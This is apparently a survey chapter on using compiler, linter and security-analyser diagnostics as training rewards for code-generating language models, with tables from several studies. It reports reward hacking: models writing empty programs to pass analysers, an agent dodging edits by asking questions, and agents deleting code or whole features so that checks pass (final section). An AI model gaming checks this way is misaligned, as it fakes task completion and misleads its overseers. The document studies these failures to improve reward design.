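A *missed error* is a fault that a tool does not report, such as the one on line 6. A *false alarm* is a report about code that does what it should. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, show a function that comes close to a false alarm. A model wrote it in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types:

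```
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
    for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
        if (n % i === 0) return i;
    }
}
```

For any whole number above 1, the loop returns the largest smaller divisor, stopping at the latest when `i` reaches 1. The compiler still rejects the function because it does not detect that the loop always returns a value for these numbers. The function returns nothing for 1, but 1 has no smaller positive divisor, so the task has no answer there either. A reward for compiling would give this program −1.

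Linters probably raise more false alarms than compilers, since many of their rules are guesses about what a programmer meant. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that static analysers produce many warnings, some of them false. When these reports are used as rewards, a false alarm penalises correct code, and a missed error gives faulty code the same score as correct code.

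No tool can avoid both false alarms and missed errors on all programs. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program will crash. Any program can be changed to catch its own errors and then divide by zero at the end. The changed program crashes exactly when the original finishes, so the tool could tell whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, including whether it sorts correctly. Practical tools therefore answer narrower questions, such as whether the types match. A tool can sometimes check that a particular program behaves as intended, but someone must first write down the intended behaviour in a form the tool can check, as users of proof assistants do.

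### What failed programs consist of

The benchmark in *SecureCodeRL* gives a rough breakdown for small models on APPS+ problems where the program reads input and prints an answer. The last column is based on what Python's tools can report.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Can a diagnostic locate it? |
|---|---|---|
| wrong output | about 60% | no |
| no output | about 25% | rarely |
| time-out | about 8% | no, the clock stops the program at an arbitrary line |
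| crash | about 5% | yes, though the reported line may not be the faulty one |
| out of memory | about 2% | sometimes |

The shares add up to 100% without counting syntax errors, so they probably cover only programs that parse. In the same benchmark, 17% of the programs by DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model did not parse, compared with 51% of CodeLlama's and 80% of StarCoder2's (both with seven billion parameters). Among the programs that did parse, few failures came with a useful line number.

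A linter can catch some of the programs in the "no output" group. In one of the paper's examples, the program reads a number and evaluates `(n * 2)` without printing it. Pylint has a warning for statements that have no effect, so it would report this line. If the program stored the result in a top-level variable and never printed it, Pylint would report nothing by default.

Compilers for typed languages catch more errors before the program runs. In the TypeScript experiments of Mündler and colleagues, an average of 94% of compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors. They count undeclared names and missing return values as type errors. In Python, an undeclared name causes an error only at runtime.

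Even so, the TypeScript compiler missed most failures. Six models each wrote four programs for each of 159 HumanEval problems, or 636 programs per model. The table gives the results in percent, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

| Model (parameters) | Does not compile | Passes all tests | Compile errors among failures | Passes, given that it compiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
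| Gemma 2 (2B) | 16.2 | 29.1 | 22.8 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 7.1 | 56.6 | 16.3 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 2.4 | 69.5 | 7.7 | 71.2 |
| CodeLlama (34B) | 13.5 | 41.0 | 22.9 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder (33B) | 4.1 | 68.9 | 13.1 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | 2.7 | 79.6 | 13.1 | 81.7 |

Across the six models, 1,624 programs failed. Of these, 33 had a syntax error and 259 had another compile error, usually a type error. The other 1,332, or 82%, compiled and then crashed or gave a wrong answer.

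Whether a mistake produces a diagnostic also depends on the language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 compile and runtime errors from seven models in C++, Java, C and Rust. It reports 2,508 numeric overflows, in which a result is too large for its type, in Rust, against 220 in Java, 145 in C and 62 in C++. In the debug mode that the study describes, Rust stops the program when a number overflows, while the other three languages usually continue with a corrupted value, which may lead to a wrong answer. Badly handled input similarly caused 1,264 crashes in Rust and 1,045 in Java, but only 69 in C++ and 36 in C, whose usual input functions skip unexpected spaces and empty lines.

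### Training moves failures from crashes to wrong answers

RLTF trains a model with a reward that targets the errors tools can report. Liu and colleagues had CodeGen, the larger of their two models, write about 20 programs for each of the 5,000 APPS test problems, before and after training. After training, fewer programs stopped with an error and more passed, but more also ran to the end and failed a test. The drop in syntax errors was especially clear. Time-outs rose slightly, which Liu and colleagues attribute to programs that used to stop at a syntax error and now run long enough to reach the time limit.

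The rise in wrong answers doesn't mean that the model got worse, because programs that stopped crashing but were still incorrect now counted as wrong answers. Liu and colleagues conclude that RLTF handles compile and runtime errors better than semantic errors, which are mistakes in what the program computes.

Dou and colleagues found something similar for StepCoder. It made compile errors less likely, most visibly on interview and competition problems, but all the models they compared still failed more often through runtime errors and wrong answers than through compile errors. They recommend that future work concentrate on runtime errors, though their analysis groups these with wrong answers, so it can't show which is the larger problem.

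If StepCoder's code follows the printed algorithm, its execution mask excludes programs that don't compile from the loss, so the model learned to avoid compile errors only from rewards on programs that did compile. That would mean a model can stop making compile errors without any penalty on the faulty line.

### Do diagnostics matter less as models improve?

On short, self-contained problems, stronger models make fewer errors that a compiler can catch, though this doesn't necessarily mean that compiler rewards will soon have little left to teach. Within the Gemma 2 family, the share of TypeScript programs that didn't compile fell from 16.2% to 2.4% as model size increased. In the C++ results of Nogueira and colleagues, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters made 2,486 compile errors, while gpt-oss:120b, a newer model with about 120 billion, made 102. Since gpt-oss:120b wrote five programs for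 each of 1,651 contest problems, at most 1.2% of its programs failed to compile.

The simplest errors disappear first. Missing imports caused more than half of the compile errors in C++, but gpt-oss:120b forgot an import only once. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, missing imports caused 532 of 571 compile errors. A reward could eliminate these errors quickly, but so could a script that adds the missing imports.

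*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) ran Pylint on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench. OpenAI's o3, a strong model of 2025, averaged 0.06 Pylint errors per program on easy problems and 0.18 on hard ones. At most 18% of its programs for hard problems therefore contain an error that Pylint detects, and fewer do if some programs contain several.

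A compile reward gives less training signal when few programs fail to compile. GRPO measures each program against its group's average, so when all 16 programs in a group compile, each gets a weight of zero. If every program had the same, independent chance of compiling, this would happen in about 65% of groups at the rate of Qwen2.5 in the table above, compared with 6% at the rate of the smallest Gemma model. In practice the errors cluster on particular problems, so even more groups would give no signal.

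But the errors that remain in stronger models are worth more to fix. Mündler and colleagues tested this without any training. Each time a model proposed a token, their system checked whether the program so far could still be completed into a well-typed one. If not, the system set that token's probability to zero and drew another. When a program generated without this system failed to compile, they replaced it with one generated with it.

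Compile errors fell by more than half, but the pass rate on newly written programs rose by only 0.3 to 3.4 percentage points, because most failures had nothing to do with types. The share of repaired programs that passed the tests varied greatly between models. The published pass rates imply that only 15 of the 99 programs by the smallest Gemma model that now compiled passed the tests. For the largest Gemma model, 17 of 26 passed, and for Qwen2.5, 15 of 21. A compile error is often the only mistake in a strong model's program, but a weak model's program usually has others too.

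### Where compile errors stay common

The decline also depends on the language and the task. In *Beyond Pass Rate*, Arefin (2026) had nine open models with 3 to 27 billion parameters solve 2,707 LeetCode problems in 12 languages, including Go, PHP, Ruby, Scala and Swift. Compile errors made up 63% of the failed submissions and were the most common kind of failure for every model, though their share was smaller for stronger models. The nine included the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, whose code had failed to compile only 2.4% of the time on HumanEval's short TypeScript functions. The two studies used different problems, languages and test setups. Some of Arefin's compile errors may also come from mistakes in how the script extracted the code from each response.

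Rust accounts for 23,416 of the 52,669 programs that did not compile in the collection of Nogueira and colleagues, more than three times as many as Java. About a sixth of Rust's baseline errors broke its ownership rules, which determine which part of a program may use or change a value. The other three languages have no such rules. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the benchmark that supplied most of these programs, found that models did better in Python, C++ and Java than in C and Rust, and that smaller models struggled most in languages with less training data. Recent models still make errors in Rust, and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues collected faulty Rust files from seven of them.

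In languages where models' code often fails to compile, a clean compile is also stronger evidence that the program is correct, so a compiler reward would probably help most with Rust and least with Python. The advantage for Rust may shrink as its training data grows.

There is less evidence for large repositories and unfamiliar libraries. Type errors should in principle stay common in both, because the model has to use functions whose names and arguments it hasn't memorised, but none of the studies above tests this. Nogueira and colleagues use self-contained contest problems, which they acknowledge leave out dependencies between files. None of the studies covers the strongest models of 2026.

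### What a clean report predicts

A program that doesn't compile can't pass its tests, so the programs that pass are all among those that compile. This makes it easy to calculate how much a clean compile tells us:

$$P(\text{passes}\mid\text{compiles}) = \frac{P(\text{passes})}{P(\text{compiles})}$$

Learning that a program compiles multiplies its chance of being correct by 1 divided by the compile rate, so a clean report is most informative for models whose programs are still mostly wrong. Qwen2.5's programs compiled 97.3% of the time, which gives a factor of 1.03 and raises the chance from 79.6% to 81.7%. In the *SecureCodeRL* benchmark, only 20.2% of StarCoder2's programs parsed, which gives a factor of almost 5 but raises the chance only from 1.3% to 6.4%.

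The other results give similar figures:

| Programs | Pass overall | Pass, given a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python, parses | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| CodeLlama 7B, Python, parses | 7.6% | 15.5% |
| Arefin's nine models, 12 languages, compiles | 11.9% | about 27% |

The last row assumes that every task in Arefin's collection ended in a submission.

Nogueira and colleagues provide another estimate, from programs whose first version did not compile. The model received the error message and could revise its program up to twice. The original error usually disappeared, but only 7% to 20% of the programs where it did then passed all tests, depending on the type of error. Programs with undeclared variables passed least often, and those with uninitialised variables most often. These programs are a poor sample of all programs, because compile errors are more common on problems the model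 finds hard. The figures may also include programs in which a new compile error had replaced the first.

The formula does not work for linters, since a program with warnings can pass every test. Arefin found that Gemma 2 had the highest lint pass rate, but Yi-Coder, with a third as many parameters, had the highest correctness. The security linter Bandit, which scans Python code for risky patterns, found nothing wrong in 99.7% of StarCoder2's programs, although only 1.3% of the programs passed their tests.

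Huang and colleagues' findings suggest why lint results and correctness diverge. Most of Pylint's messages concern conventions, not faults. On hard problems, o3 averaged 9.55 messages per program, including 7.82 about conventions and 0.18 errors. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, its developer's most accurate model, averaged 61.92, including 47.05 warnings and 0.37 errors. Putting these averages into Pylint's formula, with logical lines in place of statements, gives about 7.3 out of ten for o3 and zero for Nemotron. The gap comes almost entirely from warnings, so a reward based on the rating would mostly teach the model to avoid warnings.

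Lint results also do not reflect how difficult a problem is. o3's programs for hard problems were three times as long as its programs for easy ones but had only 50% more lint messages, so messages per 100 lines of source code fell from 52 to 26. *PROBE* found that correctness dropped sharply on harder problems, while the gap in code quality between models and human programmers did not change in the same way. Huang and colleagues add that wrong programs can look simpler than correct ones because they leave out necessary steps.

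All these pass rates count a program as correct if it passes its tests. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) checked model-written changes to open-source projects with the Clang static analyser and the projects' own tests, and two PhD students then read the changes by hand. Some changes passed every test without making the intended fix or adding the intended feature, in cases where the original change had come without a test of its own. Where the tests have such gaps, a program with a clean report is therefore less likely to be correct than the tables suggest.

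## Do linter and security warnings work as rewards?

Researchers put linter messages into rewards for two reasons. Some hope that a model that learns to avoid warnings will also pass more tests. Others want fewer warnings for their own sake, because unit tests rarely reveal faults such as a database query that an attacker could misuse or a function without type annotations. The evidence that these rewards reduce warnings is much stronger than the evidence that they help models pass more tests.

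### Pylint's rating as the only reward

Ouyang and colleagues tested the stand-in on two diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder. They trained each model on one reward at a time and kept all other settings the same. For each problem, the model wrote ten programs, and a variant of GRPO weighted them by comparing their rewards. There were five rewards:

- *any code*: 1 if a script can extract some code from the answer, otherwise 0
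- *valid syntax*: 1 if the code parses, otherwise 0
- *Pylint*: the rating out of ten, divided by ten, for code that parses
- *similarity*: a number from 0 to 1 for the overlap with a reference solution, 30% of it from the wording and 70% from the structure
- *tests*: the share of unit tests that the program passes

The table gives the scores after training, in percent.

| Reward | DiffuCoder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder: HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
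|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any code | 65.2 | 57.7 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 60.9 | 8.1 |
| valid syntax | 52.0 | 58.3 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Pylint | 67.1 | 61.7 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 61.8 | 4.0 |
| similarity | 65.7 | 60.2 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 62.5 | 7.5 |
| tests | 53.9 | 60.8 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 61.9 | 3.6 |

The HumanEval figures don't fit the paper's rule that all three sampled programs must pass, because no whole number of the 164 problems gives 53.9%. They all match a whole number of the 492 sampled programs (three per problem), so they are probably ordinary pass@1 scores averaged over three samples.

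DiffuCoder scored highest on all three benchmarks when Pylint supplied the reward. Pylint beat the test reward by 13.2 points on HumanEval, 0.9 on MBPP and 0.6 on LiveCodeBench. It also took about 9% less time per training sample, since the generated code did not have to run. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that linter rewards are better than test rewards for training a model to write correct programs.

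However, the model could learn little from the test reward in these runs, because they used the hardest of three sets of training problems. Nearly every program failed, so the reward stayed close to zero throughout, and GRPO learns nothing when all the programs sampled for a problem get the same reward. With the easiest set, similarity to the reference solution was the best single reward on HumanEval, and with the middle set, combinations of rewards did better.

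### Why a reward for any code did almost as well

The reward for producing any code at all doesn't measure whether the program works. DiffuCoder earned it almost every time from early in training, so the samples in most groups then had the same reward. The model trained this way still scored 65.2% on HumanEval, 11.3 points above the model trained on tests and only 1.9 points below the one trained on Pylint. This is surprising because training with so few differences in reward should have changed the model little.

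Ouyang and colleagues don't report the starting model's score. If it was about 65%, the Pylint reward added nine correct programs out of 492, and training on tests made the model considerably worse. The gains on MBPP and LiveCodeBench would be 4.0 and 1.5 points, which are respectable but much smaller than the 13.2 points on HumanEval.

The result for valid syntax makes even this reading uncertain. Valid syntax is also easy to achieve, so rewarding it should have left the model nearly unchanged too, but the model scored 52.0% on HumanEval, 13.2 points below the one rewarded for any code. Either a syntax reward does damage that a reward for any code doesn't, or two runs with nearly uninformative rewards can differ by 13 points by chance. Each figure comes from a single run, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The model rewarded by Pylint beat the one rewarded by tests on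 HumanEval by the same 13.2 points.

Dream-Coder offers weaker evidence that Pylint works as a reward. Pylint had the best HumanEval score, 0.6 points above the similarity reward, and was level with most other rewards on MBPP. On LiveCodeBench it scored 4.0%, about half the score of the reward for producing any code.

Combining rewards didn't help reliably either. For DiffuCoder, all five combinations of tests with other rewards scored below tests alone on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. Combining tests with the reward for any code gave 48.0% on HumanEval, less than either reward gave alone. For Dream-Coder, adding Pylint to the rewards for tests, any code and valid syntax lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 9.3% to 3.9%, but adding similarity as well raised it to 11.1%, the best result for that model. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the easy parts of a combined reward can dominate. In their training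 curves, the total reward rose as they added parts, while the test reward hardly changed.

### What the rating compares

In the previous section, a version of `top_three` that returns the three lowest scores got ten out of ten from Pylint. This correct version gets zero under Pylint's default rules:

```
def top_three(scores):
    return sorted(scores, reverse=True)[:3]
```

The code has two statements and gets two convention messages, because the file and the function both lack descriptions, so the formula gives 10 − 10 × 2/2 = 0. With those two rules switched off, both versions would get 10. Either way, the rating doesn't favour the correct program.

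Because standard GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in a group, it can also turn small differences in style into large weights. Suppose all ten programs fail their tests, nine have a Pylint rating of 9.5 and one has 8.5. The lower-rated program gets a weight of −3 and the others get +0.33 each, the same weights as if nine programs had passed every test and one had failed. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in coding agents, left out the division when it trained its own model. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the division magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

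### Ruff warnings on the tokens responsible

A rating for the whole program doesn't use the line numbers in the linter's messages. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, convert the messages of Ruff, another Python linter, into rewards for individual tokens. They train with PPO, and the reward at token *t* is a weighted sum:

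$$R_t = \lambda_{sync} R_{sync}(t) + \lambda_{lint} R_{lint}(t) + \lambda_{KL} R_{KL}(t) + \sum_i \lambda_i R_i(t)$$

*R*_sync comes from a grammar checker that flags tokens that break Python's syntax while the model is writing. *R*_lint comes from Ruff, which checks the finished program. A script finds the text that each message refers to and assigns the reward to its tokens. *R*_KL is the usual penalty for differing from the original model. The last term covers task-specific rewards, which for general programming are the unit tests and the match between the program's data flow and that of a reference solution.

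The weights were 0.7 for the tests and 0.1 each for syntax, linter and data flow. A failed test doesn't show which tokens are wrong, so the method spreads the test result evenly over all code tokens. If the parts are on similar scales, most of the reward isn't tied to specific tokens.

The Ruff part of the reward can also penalise harmless code. For the ten-line function from the first section, with its colon restored, Ruff's default rules give one message, about the unused import of `math` on line 1. The linter reward would penalise this import but not the three lines that make the function crash or return the wrong result.

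Spreading the test result evenly also gives later tokens less weight, because PPO weights each token by the rewards from that point on. Suppose a 100-token program passes its tests and gets a reward of 0.7, spread as 0.007 per token. Without discounting, and with an untrained critic, the first token gets a weight of 0.70, the fiftieth about 0.36 and the last 0.007. If the whole reward came at the end of the program, every token would get 0.70. A trained critic doesn't correct the imbalance, since its predictions shrink in the same proportion. The test result therefore has the least influence on the end of a function, where the return value often decides whether the function is correct. If the method doesn't divide the reward by the length, longer programs get more reward in total. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues name length bias as a problem for future work.

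They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on 5,000 programming tasks. Its pass@1 rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+. These are large gains, but the experiment doesn't show where they came from, because it compares the trained model only with the model before this training. Ordinary PPO on the same tests might have gained just as much. The researchers also ran no ablation that removes Ruff's messages or applies them to the whole program instead of to particular tokens, though they call for such ablations.

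In the paper's second experiment, the model wrote Python programs that control a simulated service robot. The simulator supplied 0.8 of the reward, and syntax and Ruff supplied 0.1 each. The table shows the results on the 80 test tasks, with a larger untrained model for comparison.

| Outcome | 1.5B, untrained | 1.5B, trained | 7B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 | 5 |
| physically impossible action | 3 | 28 | 19 |
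| ran, but did not do the task | 0 | 27 | 26 |
| success | 0 | 14 | 30 |

After training, 41 of the 80 programs ran to the end in the simulator, compared with none before, which the paper describes as a 51% reduction in execution failures. As in RLTF, training removed crashes more easily than it produced correct programs. Of the 69 programs that no longer had a Python error, 14 did the task. It's unclear how much the linter contributed, because a program with a Python error also can't do well in the simulator, whose score had eight times the weight of Ruff's.

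### Security flaws and missing annotations as the target

The case for analysers is stronger when their reports describe what the developer wants to avoid. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built a system called REAL for two such goals, security and maintainability. A typical security flaw is SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command:

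```
query = f"SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < {max_price}"
cur.execute(query)
```

A user who enters `100` gets the cheap rooms. A user who enters `0 OR 1=1` gets every room, because the database reads the added words as part of the condition. The safe version passes the input separately, so that the database always treats it as a value:

```
query = "SELECT name FROM rooms WHERE price < ?"
cur.execute(query, (max_price,))
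```

Both versions return the same rooms for any ordinary number, so unit tests with ordinary inputs can't distinguish them, but REAL's detector can. It marks where outside input enters the program and where that input could do harm, such as a database call. It then traces the data and reports a flaw if the input can reach a dangerous place without a safeguard. Yao and colleagues wrote such analyses for 18 entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. The entries include command injection, missing authorisation and weak cryptography.

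Yao and colleagues first tried existing tools and found CodeQL, a widely used analyser, unexpectedly ineffective on one of their benchmarks. Most such tools try to avoid false alarms. REAL's detector accepts more false alarms so that it misses fewer flaws. The researchers see this as an advantage in training because it pushes the model towards code that is easy to analyse, but it also means that some safe programs lose reward.

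For maintainability, REAL runs mypy with settings that require annotations, so a model can't avoid type errors by leaving them out.

The quality reward is 1 if the analysis finds nothing and 0 if it finds anything. The function reward is the share of unit tests that the program passes. REAL averages the two, and a program that doesn't run gets −1:

$$r = \alpha\, r_{quality} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{function}$$

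With equal weights, a clean program that passes every test gets 1. A program that passes every test but has a flaw gets 0.5, and so does a clean program that fails every test. The reward does not depend on where a flaw is, although mypy reports the line of each type error and the security analysis traces the path the data takes.

Yao and colleagues added the tests after early experiments that rewarded only quality. The model learned to produce empty code or only comments, in which the analysis finds no flaws. This is *reward hacking*, raising the reward without doing the task the reward was meant to measure.

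### Results of REAL, with and without each part

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers many kinds of security flaw and has 164 test tasks. SafeSQL covers only SQL injection and has 85. The third set covers maintainability and has 519. It is called APPS+, but it is a different selection from the APPS+ that Dou and colleagues made for StepCoder. The table shows the results for the largest model. Each cell gives the percentages of programs that pass all tests, that have no findings from the analysis, and that meet both conditions.

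| Training | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ (mypy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 |
| supervised, on clean solutions | 86.6 / 51.2 / 46.3 | 81.2 / 89.4 / 72.9 | 52.6 / 86.9 / 46.6 |
| tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 |
| analysis only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 |
| both (REAL) | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 |

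The combined reward produced by far the most programs that were both correct and clean, with very little loss in either correctness or cleanliness. On SafeSQL, for example, 85.9% of REAL's programs passed the tests, compared with 87.1% after training on tests alone.

Training on tests alone made the model's code less secure on SafeSQL. The number of programs with no reported injection flaw fell from 75 of 85 to five, while the number that passed their tests rose from 55 to 74. The tests did not reward safe queries. Training only on tests may therefore remove good habits that the model already had, and a team won't notice unless it checks for them.

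On SecCodePLT+, supervised training on safe solutions produced more programs that passed their tests than REAL did at every model size. With the smallest model, it also produced more that met both conditions, 45.7% against 39.6%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning needing a reasonably strong starting model.

In the examples shown from SafeSQL, the model learned to write safe queries before it learned to write correct ones. An early program pasted the user's input into the query and joined two conditions with AND where the task required OR. A later one used placeholders but still used AND, and the final one was both safe and correct. Across training, the quality reward levelled off earlier than the test reward. This makes sense because the safe pattern is the same for every query, while the correct condition differs from task to task.

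### Does a mypy reward make programs more correct?

REAL's experiment on APPS+ also tests the stand-in, because one of its runs used mypy without unit tests. It includes the baselines that the Pylint study lacks. The table shows how many of the 519 problems each model solved, regardless of what mypy reported about the solutions. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
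|---|---|---|---|
| none | 102 | 259 | 306 |
| mypy only | 23 | 242 | 293 |
| tests only | 130 | 291 | 346 |
| mypy and tests | 159 | 288 | 346 |

Training with mypy as the only reward lowered correctness at every model size. The smallest model fared worst, losing more than three quarters of its correct solutions. Adding mypy to the tests made no difference for the 7-billion-parameter model and almost none for the middle one. Only the smallest model improved, solving 29 more problems.

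Most of the improvement in mypy's reports probably comes from type annotations. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model produced clean code 15.8% of the time, and asking for maintainable code in the prompt raised this to 23.1%. A single missing return type fails the check. Adding one makes the code easier to maintain but doesn't change what it computes, which would explain why the share of clean programs could rise to 94.4% while correctness fell slightly.

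### One detector for training and scoring

REAL uses the same detector to reward the model and to score the quality of its code. A score of 100% on SafeSQL therefore means only that the detector found no flaw in 85 programs. If the detector misses a certain kind of injection, training doesn't discourage it and the score doesn't count it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors rely on approximations and don't cover every type of flaw.

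The same problem affects their comparison with safety tests, which run a program on hostile inputs. When these tests replaced the detector as the quality reward, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote clean code on SecCodePLT+ 46.9% of the time, compared with 82.9% for REAL. The detector determined what counted as clean in both cases, so the comparison favours the model trained on it. REAL also did better on the functional tests, which are independent of the detector, scoring 75.6% against 63.4%. A fairer comparison would also score both models on safety tests that neither had seen in training.

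### A security reward that never varied

A security reward also needs tasks on which the model sometimes writes insecure code. *SecureCodeRL* combines its staged correctness score with a Bandit-based penalty, weighted 0.6 and 0.4. It trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on contest problems and tested it on 20 prompts. Bandit found nothing in any of the programs, so the security part of the reward was the same for all of them and did not affect the comparison.

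Contest problems are poorly suited to security training because their solutions read and print numbers, with few opportunities for unsafe calls. The constant part of the reward also sets a high floor, since an empty or unparsable program gets 0.4 if Bandit finds nothing in it.

The other results cover only 20 cases, too few to support a conclusion. The supervised model's programs parsed in 9 of them. Two of the three PPO runs did worse, with 3 and 5. The third, which continued an earlier PPO run, reached 12 and produced the only program that passed any test. The published average rewards also don't fit the formula. The supervised model's average is 0.40, but with nine programs earning at least 0.2 for valid syntax, it should be at least 0.45. The average probably uses the plain share of tests passed instead of the staged score. The paper calls the experiment a pilot and lists a larger evaluation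 and ablations as next steps.

### Rewards on security-relevant tokens

None of the security rewards above targets a specific part of the program. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) does reward particular tokens, but a language model chooses them, not an analyser. This teacher model reads each program and marks the tokens that implement a safeguard, and each marked token earns a fixed bonus. If the teacher finds a vulnerability, the method divides a penalty equally among all the program's tokens, whereas RLTF penalises particular lines.

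Quan and colleagues ran the kind of ablation that the work with Ruff lacks. The table shows their results, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on three security benchmarks. CWEval counts C and C++ programs that are both correct and secure, while the other two count secure programs.

| Training | CWEval | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.9 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| supervised | 32.7 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
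| supervised, then PPO | 30.8 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| supervised, then PPO with token rewards | 38.5 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

PPO without the token rewards made the supervised model slightly worse on every benchmark, while PPO with them produced the best model. The CWEval figures fit a test set of 52 tasks, in which case the last two rows differ by four tasks. The ablation also seems to remove the separate security signal, not just its location, because the teacher's judgement reaches the model only through the bonus and the penalty. A run that gives the same bonus to the whole program would show whether marking individual tokens matters.

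When there are no unit tests, security rewards also need a safeguard against empty programs. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses a learned vulnerability detector for its reward and compares each program with the one the model wrote for the same prompt before training. A program earns a high reward only if it is secure and resembles the earlier version in length and structure. The method assumes the earlier version did roughly the right thing.

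### Linter errors in the training of coding agents

A coding agent edits files and runs tools over many steps, so it can receive a reward for each edit. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes basing it on how the number of diagnostics changes. A language server, the program that supplies an editor with error messages and definitions, checks the code after each action. In the simplest case, without discounting, the reward is:

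$$r = -w_D\,\Delta D + w_S\,\Delta S + w_A\,\Delta A - w_E\,E$$

Δ is the change the action causes. *D* is the number of diagnostics, *S* measures whether a planned edit has passed safety checks, *A* is the tool's confidence that it has found the place in the code the agent meant, and *E* is 1 if the tool reports an error. In Zhang's example, an action removes three diagnostics, moves *S* from 0 to 1 and raises *A* by 0.24. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on these changes, the reward is 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.024 = 1.924.

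Over a whole task, the diagnostic terms add up to *w*_D times the difference between the first and the last count, so an agent gains nothing by introducing five errors and then removing them. The total is the same as for an outcome reward on the final number of diagnostics, but it is divided among the actions, so the action that removed an error gets the credit. Like any count of diagnostics, this reward misses wrong answers. Zhang presents it as an addition to a reward for completing the task, and provides a design and proofs but no results from a trained model.

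Cursor, which makes a widely used coding tool, released its first coding model, Composer, in October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Composer*). In its announcement, Cursor reported that the model learned during reinforcement learning, without specific instruction, to fix linter errors and to write and run unit tests. According to notes on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, published by the conference organiser AI Engineer, the agent can call about ten tools in both training and use, one of which checks linter messages.

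Here the linter supplies information rather than a reward. The agent reads the messages, decides whether to act on them, and gets its reward for the finished work. A false alarm does little harm because the agent can ignore it without a penalty, while acting on a useful message can raise the reward by improving the work. Cursor doesn't report a comparison with training without the linter tool, so its account doesn't show how much the tool improved the model.

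Composer 2, the 2026 successor, does have rewards for coding style and communication, according to Cursor, along with penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. In its description, Cursor doesn't explain how it scores style or whether it uses a linter. The main reward depends on whether the code is correct, concise and in line with good engineering practice.

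Cursor also ran into a version of the empty-program problem, which it describes in a post on training Composer with feedback from real users. The reward came partly from the edits the model made, and the model received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

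## How can a model satisfy the checker without solving the task?

REAL's early models learned to write empty programs because an analyser finds no faults in them. There is good evidence that models also get clean reports by deleting code that fails, but much less evidence of other shortcuts.

### Five shortcuts

The examples use the faulty `mean_passing` function from the first section, with its colon restored. Mypy flags line 9, `count = count + "1"`, which crashes when it runs.

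A model can replace the function with a trivial one that compiles:

```
def mean_passing(scores: list[int], mark: int) -> float:
    return 0.0
```

mypy accepts this *stub*, a placeholder that has the right name and arguments but does none of the work. Pylint at least warns that the function never uses its arguments. The stub even returns the right answer whenever no score reaches the mark. Apart from the empty programs in REAL, Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, name stubs and unconditional `return` statements as shortcuts that a reward for compiling can rank alongside real repairs.

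A model can also delete the line that fails, marked here with a minus sign:

```
     total = total + score
-    count = count + "1"
```

The mypy message disappears, but `count` now stays at zero, so the function divides by zero on every input. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often coding agents do this. The study planted breaches of project rules in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects, such as a database module that imports a web page's code. Three Claude models each worked on every change five times per setting, for 125 runs per model and setting. The table counts the runs in which the fault disappeared because the agent had removed the new feature, usually by deleting its file.

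| What the agent received | Haiku 4.5 (small) | Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | Fable 5.1 (large) |
|---|---|---|---|
| only a request to review and fix the change | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| a checker's findings | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| the same, plus a report if it removed a file | 7 | 2 | 0 |

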